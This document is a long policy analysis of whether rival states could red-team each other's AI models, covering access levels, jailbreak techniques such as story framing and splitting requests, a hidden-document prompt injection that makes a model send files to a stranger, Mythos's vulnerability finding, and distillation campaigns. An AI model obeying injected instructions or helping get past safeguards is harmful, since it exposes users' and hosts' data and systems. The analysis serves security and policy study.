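# What Rival Experts Could Learn from Testing a State's AI Models, and Whether the Leak Can Be Contained

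## What would it mean to let a rival's experts test an AI model?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and government institutes in the United States and Britain have teams that do the same. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed that a state let a rival's experts test its advanced AI models this way, and expect the same in return. The host is the state whose model is tested, or the company under that state's law that built the model. The tester is the rival's team of experts. If the United States and China made such a bargain, each would be host and tester in turn.

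A government that fears a rival's model could help terrorists make a pathogen, or escape its operators' control, has little to go on except the developer's own account. That account is usually a system card, which describes the model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of the developer's own red-teaming. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, explains why outsiders struggle to check these cards. The cards often describe the base model, which is the product of the first stage of training, but the public gets a version that has been trained further to behave well, so anyone who repeats the tests on the public version is testing a different model. A rival state may also have reason to overstate what its models can do, to deter an enemy,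 or to understate it, to delay the enemy's reaction. The state hosting the tests has an interest in them too, because even if its model is safe, its word alone will not persuade a government that expects it to lie.

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safety training without the developer's permission. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The software uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many current models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many developers hide this trace from customers or show only a summary.

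A red-teaming exercise starts with a question, such as whether the model would give an untrained person real help with a chemical weapon. Testers who know the subject then write requests as someone with bad intentions would. When the model refuses, they try to get around the refusal, perhaps by putting the request in a story or splitting it into parts that each look harmless. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Testers may also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a computer to run code on, because a model can often do more with tools than in conversation. Trying to get the best performance a model is capable of is called elicitation.

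*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), an article for the security-law site Lawfare, distinguishes red-teaming from evaluation, which measures a model's abilities and safety with set questions, puzzles and simulations. It warns that neither method can reveal everything a model can do, because nobody can prompt it for long enough. A test can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and a suspicious government will read a clean result with that in mind.

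### The ladder of access

How much testers can find depends on how much access to the model they are given. That access can range roughly from what any customer has to what only the developer has.

| Access level | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Public chat | Type requests into the same website or app as any customer, and read the finished answers |
| Programming interface | Send requests from the tester's own software, by the thousand if the host allows it, and adjust settings; some interfaces also return the probabilities of the tokens |
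| Version without safeguards | Query the model with its filters off or its training to refuse removed, so that refusals no longer hide what it can do |
| Reasoning traces | Read the model's working as well as its answer |
| Fine-tuning | Supply examples on which the host trains a copy of the model further, then query the altered copy; the weights stay with the host |
| Weights | Run the model directly, change it at will and examine the calculation inside it |
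| Documents and staff | Read the records of training, data and earlier tests, and question the people who did the work |

Access to a model through its programming interface can be very different from access to a version without safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from June 2026, are an example. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Mythos is the underlying model, and that Fable is built on it with safeguards meant to keep users away from its powerful cybersecurity abilities. A tester with access only to Fable would learn a good deal about the safeguards but much less about the underlying model.

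The ladder is only a rough order, since a host can grant some of the upper levels in limited form. Shoker and colleagues note that a published system card can inform outsiders about a model's abilities without giving them the model or the research details needed to rebuild it. Access to weights can mean a supervised afternoon with the model on the host's machines, or a copy on a disk. The difference matters a great deal to the host, who can close an account or end a visit but cannot take back a copied file.

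### Four kinds of leak

Leakage is anything of strategic or commercial value that testers learn beyond the answer to their safety question. Most immediately, they learn what the model can do. A team that spends weeks testing it will find out how well it writes software or plans an attack on a network, and so how far ahead or behind the host is. Testers will also learn the model's weak points. A jailbreak they find may work just as well on the version that the host's ministries and companies use, until someone fixes it.

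The other two kinds concern the model as a product. Testers could copy its abilities by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). American companies have already accused Chinese competitors of campaigns to do this through ordinary accounts. Testers could also infer how the host built the model, because its responses may contain clues about its size, its design and the text it learned from. In the extreme case, called model extraction, an outsider works out some of the model's weights from its responses to queries.

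What testers learn about a model's abilities is hard to separate from the purpose of the test. If they find that a model can break into a power company's network, they have learned about both a safety risk and the host's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some people in Washington see this as a benefit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks would give the United States useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can read those remarks too, and draw their own conclusions about what an American tester would be looking for.

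### Red-teaming as a confidence-building measure

The case for testing between states comes from arms control. Confidence-building measures make rivals more predictable to each other without a binding treaty. Examples include hotlines, invitations to watch military exercises, and exchanges of data on troop movements. Such measures are easy to start and easy to drop. The 2023 workshop listed collaborative red-teaming as one such measure for AI, along with incident sharing and system cards. Its specific purpose was to support the system cards, which outsiders cannot verify on their own.

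The Lawfare article goes further and proposes a data exchange modelled on Cold War practice. It cites as precedent the missile launch notices that Russia kept sending to the United States after invading Ukraine. Shoker and colleagues suggest that two states could hold private red-teaming exercises, much as diplomats hold war games, so that each side could see how the other's model behaves in a controlled setting. If trust grew, the two states could later exchange their red teams' prompts and answer questionnaires about their data.

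The article argues that red-teaming shows what a model can do with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. It cites a public event at the DefCon hacking convention in 2023, where several American companies let visitors attack their models. The event is fair evidence that companies will let strangers test their models, but weak evidence about testing by a rival state, which would send specialists backed by a laboratory and would probably ask for more than public chat. The argument also covers only one of the four leaks, the inference of how a model was built. It doesn't cover knowledge of the model's abilities, which the proposed exercise is meant to share.

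The workshop paper is more cautious about whether states would agree at all. It notes that states dislike security agreements that expose their capabilities, and that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low. It suggests that rivals might still share safety research while withholding performance research, because the two are partly separate. For states unwilling to go as far as testing, the paper lists disclosures that would reveal less. A government could describe how it checks its systems, or simply name the officials who must approve a worrying capability.

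### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have so far agreed to something closer to those modest steps than to a joint test. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during the September trade talks as the first such dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

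Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In such an exchange, each government describes how it tests its own models but gives the rival no access to them. Even this was an American item. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list it. On the Chinese side, a commentary by the social-media account Yuyuan Tantian, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), did not include mutual testing either. It named three subjects for the meeting: a shared scale of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider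 framework in which more countries have a voice.

Whether a separate November round took place is unclear. By 17 November, EconoTimes noted, the governments had announced no date for one apart from the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Xi and Trump met there on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI are public:

- Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, in the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump").
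- Trump told NBC that both men wanted "at least minimum guardrails" and had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human being should be involved in any major military decision, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

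None of the three mentions model testing. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026). He complained that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

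### The legal obstacle

Even a willing American company could not simply invite a Chinese team to test its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable models have since returned to public sale, but the order shows how far the government thinks its powers reach. An order with the same terms would bar Chinese experts, whether in California or Beijing, from even the lowest level of access, public chat.

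Officials told Anthropic that they had issued the order after learning of a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, Kahn reported. Anthropic replied that the technique opened up Mythos's cyber abilities in only one specific instance, and that it could draw similar abilities from other companies' public models. A red team's job is to find jailbreaks, so a company that let a rival's experts test its model would risk having its own government stop it selling the model if they succeeded.

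Older rules also limit what testers may discuss. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict sharing certain weapons-related information with foreigners, including some information that has civilian uses. The 2023 workshop paper reports that many AI companies therefore red-team only with information the rules don't restrict. A test between states under the same limits would have to avoid some of the weapons questions that a rival most wants answered. Washington could solve this by granting permission, but its policy has been getting stricter. A Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos has already been refused, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

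## What would testers learn about a model's abilities and weak points?

A safety test gives a rival's experts a reason to spend days or weeks with a model and record everything it does, an opportunity an intelligence service would also want. In spring 2026, a Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose many uses include finding software flaws, showed how readily officials think of access as an intelligence opportunity.

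### The request for Mythos

Attackers break into computers using exploits, which are programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities, or flaws in software. A flaw that the software's makers don't know about is called a zero-day, and it is valuable because no fix exists yet. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, on 7 April 2026 and said it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had not trained it specially for this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone.

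Carlini's team at Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, and gave Mythos a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. Mythos read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. When it confirmed a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and used a final copy to check whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

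A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In another experiment, the models had to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

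Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners that received it, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their job was to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, a later version. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let the company supply some "trusted partners" again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that this group had more than 100 members. Since October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

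At a conference in Singapore in April, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access to Mythos, and they refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, and Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* summarised that report for the business site Sherwood News. Officials in Washington saw the request as a possible attempt to get the model for the Chinese government. Another summary, Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, describes the conference as a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that often prepare the way for official ones. It adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, though this is their inference.

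By August, officials in Beijing feared the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China. They also asked why Anthropic would not let China have it for normal purposes, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Both governments had reasonable concerns. Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones and need to repair it just as much, but searching a program for flaws is the same work whether the goal is to fix it or attack it.

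### Testers can keep what the model finds

Testing most models gives testers a set of answers, but testing Mythos could also give them software vulnerabilities. The most convincing test would yield the most useful ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model may have read about known flaws during training, so success with an old flaw might only reflect memory, whereas the model must have worked out a flaw that nobody knew about (a zero-day). Testers who want solid evidence will therefore ask for zero-days, and if the host lets them choose the software, they can choose programs that the host's ministries rely on.

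When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Anthropic has professionals check the most serious reports before sending them to the software's makers, then waits up to 135 days before publishing details. A rival that learned of a flaw during a test could have months to use it. The host can log everything the model writes, so it would have the same information and could get the flaw fixed first. That would make the tester's knowledge less valuable, but only if the host can keep up. Checking and repairing flaws takes human time, while a run costs less than $20 at the OpenBSD price, so money would not limit the testers much.

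The Firefox experiment suggests a safer test. The makers of Firefox had already fixed those flaws in the next version, so the exploits were useless against an up-to-date browser. They still showed that the model could turn a known weakness into a working attack, but not that it could find the weakness itself, which is the ability that alarmed both governments. To test that ability, the two sides could commission new software that contains planted flaws and is never put to use. Success on such a program would be weaker evidence that the model could find flaws in a system like OpenBSD, which experts have been checking for decades.

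### How far ahead is the host?

Testers can also work out how strong a secret model is compared with their own country's models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this calculation openly for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

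p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and expressed each model's ability as a score, with every 200 extra points tripling the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a given task are roughly twelve times as high. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 lagged by about eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier.

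DeepSeek's own figures made the gap look smaller. By CAISI's reading, the results DeepSeek chose to publish put V4 level with American models only two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes, however, that DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

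If the developer's account can be off by six months for a model that anyone can examine, a rival has even more reason to want to test a secret one itself. It also wouldn't need many questions to do so. CAISI's cyber test has 285 challenges, with up to a million tokens allowed for each. A host could limit usage enough to prevent wholesale copying, and testers could still learn how far ahead the host is.

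Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was one of the former officials who valued AI talks for what they would reveal about China. Chow reported that Chu asked at an Asia Society event in July 2026 whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was speaking about talks, which reveal only what officials choose to say, and a test would reveal a good deal more.

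### Methods for getting the most out of a model

A model's score depends partly on how the testers use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this instruction made language models much better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Anyone who learns a trick like that can use it on their own models the same day, so Bucknall and colleagues regard methods for drawing out a model's abilities as particularly sensitive.

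During a test, either side can learn these methods from the other. The host may have to share its best prompts and tools, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or the way the tester ran it. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings partly for this reason, though DeepSeek had already published them. If the testers bring better methods, the host can read them in its logs and use them in its next product.

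How much a host loses depends on what it has already published. Anthropic described its procedure for Mythos in enough detail for a competent team to copy, so a tester who watched the procedure in use would learn little. A host would lose more if testers saw methods that a developer keeps private, but outsiders have no good way to estimate how much. Even a list of test tasks has some value to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could use a test of that ability to measure progress.

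### Weak points that outlast the test

Suppose testers discover that an instruction hidden in a document makes the model send files to a stranger. If one of the host's ministries uses the same model to sort its post, the rival now knows how to steal that ministry's files.

Friendly testers found the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the June order. They were researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Keegan reports that Amazon's chief executive discussed the jailbreak with officials. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), anonymous sources told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

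A developer may also decide not to fix a jailbreak, and testers could then keep using it through an ordinary account. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not think the Fable jailbreak was serious and refused to fix it. Anthropic said the technique could also affect other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, a rival that tests one company's model could learn how to attack another company's, and that second company might never hear about it.

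### What does a test add to what the rival already knows?

A rival also learns about a state's models by studying public models, reading developers' papers and spying. What testers learn counts as a leak, and against testing, only if the rival wouldn't have learned it in these other ways.

If a model is already on sale, testers would learn almost nothing new about its abilities through public chat. Anthropic bars customers in China, but Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese companies large and small have used its models anyway. Anthropic has begun asking some customers for photo identification, which may reduce this use but won't erase what Chinese engineers have already learned. Testers would learn more if the host also gave them access to a version without safeguards.

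Outsiders usually know less about an unreleased model, though Anthropic had published a surprising amount about Mythos. From April anyone could read its test scores, the method for finding flaws and the approximate cost. A Chinese tester would also have learned the unpublished flaws, where the model fails and how it performs on software that matters to China. Testing would also have shown whether Anthropic was telling the truth, which could be very useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defence. Even the US government seems to have been unsure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes some of the instability in American policy to confusion about what the technology can do.

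The baseline also rises over time. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected other developers to have similar abilities before long, and by August the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a model said to rival some of the best American ones. Knowing what a secret model can do may therefore be much less useful after a few months. Jailbreaks and unpatched flaws also become less useful, but how quickly depends on how fast the host and the software's makers fix them.

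A weakness of this argument is that a host can't see the whole baseline. It knows what its companies have published but not what the rival's spies have taken. If it assumes the rival already has everything, it will give away too much in a test, but if it assumes the spies have taken nothing, it may refuse a test that would have taught the rival very little.

The two countries also start with unequal knowledge of each other's models. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can study those models without asking, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, but a Chinese team can't do the same with Mythos. If each side let the other test its strongest current model, the Chinese side would probably learn more, unless China had a secret model to show.

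### What testers give away

Information also leaks from the tester to the host, because the host can log every prompt. A question about a particular pathogen shows that the tester's government worries about that pathogen, and a very detailed question may contain part of the answer. The problem is worse for cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues note that a country may need to use detailed knowledge of its own infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI could do to it. If Chinese testers wanted to know whether Mythos could break into the software that runs China's power grid, they would have to give that software to a model on American servers, where the host could log both the software and any flaws the model found.

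Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this by testing only less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would protect the testers' secrets, but it would leave out the dangers that made their government want a test.

Good test questions also lose their value once a developer has seen them, since the developer can train the next model on them. DeepSeek V4 looked much weaker on CAISI's private questions than on the public ones, partly because DeepSeek had not seen the private ones. CAISI kept them private by downloading the weights and running the model itself. When the model stays on the host's computers, testers have to hand over their questions unless they can find a way to encrypt them. A government with only a few good tests might save them for a model it really fears.

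### When it pays to show an ability

Sometimes a state wants its rival to know what it can do. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied military abilities that work only while the enemy is unaware of them, such as a secret way into its computers. If a state reveals one, the enemy may be deterred but may also find a defence. If it keeps the ability secret, the enemy will underestimate the state. Green and Long argue that a state can benefit from revealing such an ability in a long peacetime rivalry. A state is more likely to do so if it has other ways to do the same job and the enemy would be slow to respond.

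Their main example is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long described in International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, and it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war. It kept this ability secret because it thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability, and their admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew they had to.

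By the same reasoning, a host should hide any single unpatched flaw, because the rival can fix it with a few lines of code. The host can more safely reveal that its model can find thousands of flaws, since the rival would have to check and repair nearly all its software. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it published the model's results but kept most of the flaws secret. For some of the secret flaws, it released a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the hidden report. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the report when it released the hash.

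The United States may have done the same with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) describe how the US let the Soviets see that the technology worked while allegedly feeding them false information about how it worked. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, also recommends revealing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical details. This is harder in a test, because the testers choose many of the questions and will look for whatever the host left out. A staged demonstration would give the host more control, but a suspicious rival would find it much less convincing.

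Revealing a capability is also riskier with AI than with submarines, because a rival AI developer may be only months behind, whereas the Soviets could not quickly build what the Americans had. Learning that something is possible also helps the rival decide where to put its effort. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discussed the risk of technology spreading in an exchange about Green and Long's article. Long adds that a state should get a lasting political gain in return for revealing a capability, because the rival will use the time to catch up. A host that let its rival test a model in exchange for one friendly summit would lose its advantage within months and gain little in return.

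## Can a model be copied from its answers, and would a test yield enough of them?

A rival that learns what a model can do still has to build its own. Distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, would save it some of that work. Testers take home the many outputs a safety test produces, so a host will want to know whether they could train a copy on them. US officials say Chinese companies have already done this on a large scale, using outputs collected through ordinary accounts. Comparing the number of answers collected in those campaigns with the number produced in past red-teaming exercises gives a rough idea of whether a test would supply enough.

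### How distillation works

The copier starts with a set of prompts that call for the skill the student should learn. It sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the answer, including the working if the teacher shows it. A careful copier then throws out answers that are wrong or garbled. Finally, the copier trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give an example of a useful answer. The question is how many miles Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The teacher works out that a year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 in nine years. During training, the software shows the student the question and the first part of this answer, and checks what probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote next. It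 then changes the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely. It does this for every token of every answer, and tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token, given the question and the earlier tokens. A token the student gives a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gives 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most where it was least likely to write the teacher's token. Because the answer includes the steps as well as the result, the student may learn a method it can use on other questions.

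When Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015, they had a richer source in mind. The original method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only the token it picked. If q is the teacher's probability for a token v, the loss becomes:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance of coming next and "therefore" a 30% chance. A saved answer contains only the word the teacher picked, while the full probabilities show that either word would fit. A student trained on enough saved answers learns the same probabilities, since "therefore" will appear in about 30% of them, but it needs many more answers to do so.

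Customers can't use the original distillation method on most commercial models. It needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the companies' programming interfaces don't return them. Some return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Testers with the weights could calculate all of them, but anyone who takes the weights home already has the model and doesn't need distillation. Copying a model from outside therefore nearly always means training on the text it produces.

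### What students learn from a stronger model

In 2023 there were good reasons to think that copying a model from its answers didn't work very well. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly learned ChatGPT's style. People who compared the answers often rated the small models' as highly as ChatGPT's, but the small models did little better than before on tests of knowledge and reasoning that their training examples had not covered.

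Reasoning models made distillation much more useful, because their answers contain long working that a student model can learn from. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 by training several smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on the output of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the smallest student scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. How much a student can learn depends on its size and on the subject.

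Allouah's team tested commercial models as teachers by training copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with three billion parameters, on the written working of three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the questions and final answers. GSM8K is a test of school arithmetic problems like the one about Jack.

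| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Working from Gemini | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Working from Claude | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Working from GPT | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The rise on GSM8K is impressive, but some of it probably came from skill the student already had. The teachers' working may have drawn out that skill as much as it added to it. The untrained version was a raw base model, which may be able to do some arithmetic but still fail to set out an answer the way the test requires. Meta's own chat version of the same model scores about 78% on GSM8K.

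On MATH, training on the teacher's working as well as its final answers raised the student's score by one to five percentage points over training on final answers alone. The gain is small, which may be partly because the researchers cut each answer off after about 1,000 tokens in the main experiments, which used an open model as teacher. Under that limit the teacher scored 62% on MATH, whereas Epoch AI lists it at 93%. Hard problems need longer working, so a student trained on shortened answers misses some of it.

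The open teacher in those experiments was one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which has seven billion parameters and which anyone can download. A student trained on its answers reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. It did as well as the students of the commercial models, although its teacher was far weaker. The experiments covered only school and competition maths, and the student was very small. A stronger student learning to write software might benefit more from a stronger teacher. Still, someone trying to copy a model can sometimes get most of what they want from a free one.

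The researchers trained their student models on only about 5,000 problems in the main runs. A rival could collect that many answers in almost any test, enough to improve one narrow skill. Copying a model's general ability takes much more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing, and saves far more if the company cares about only a few narrow ones. Epoch doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing, which is about what many Chinese developers face.

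### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic bars customers in China, so Chinese developers who want Claude's answers have to go through intermediaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three of these developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and the model's response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

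In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The company alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might use.

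The accounts' requests revealed their purpose. Anthropic describes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt would not look suspicious on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which produced reasoning traces even though Anthropic had not shown Claude's own. They also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error.

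MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records, and in some cases traced accounts to particular researchers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. In September, the company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories in China, including the phone maker Xiaomi's, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ.

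The US government made its own accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

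### Errors in the advisory, and China's reply

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company used twelve American models to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those twelve existed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, after even the agencies' own period had ended. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative were available in time. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the most obvious one to copy when training R1.

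The agencies may have meant the later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released under much the same names during 2025. If so, DeepSeek may well have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one of them, but it couldn't have used it for the original R1, whose low cost made the company famous. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but most of the models they list couldn't have supplied that data. Their list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

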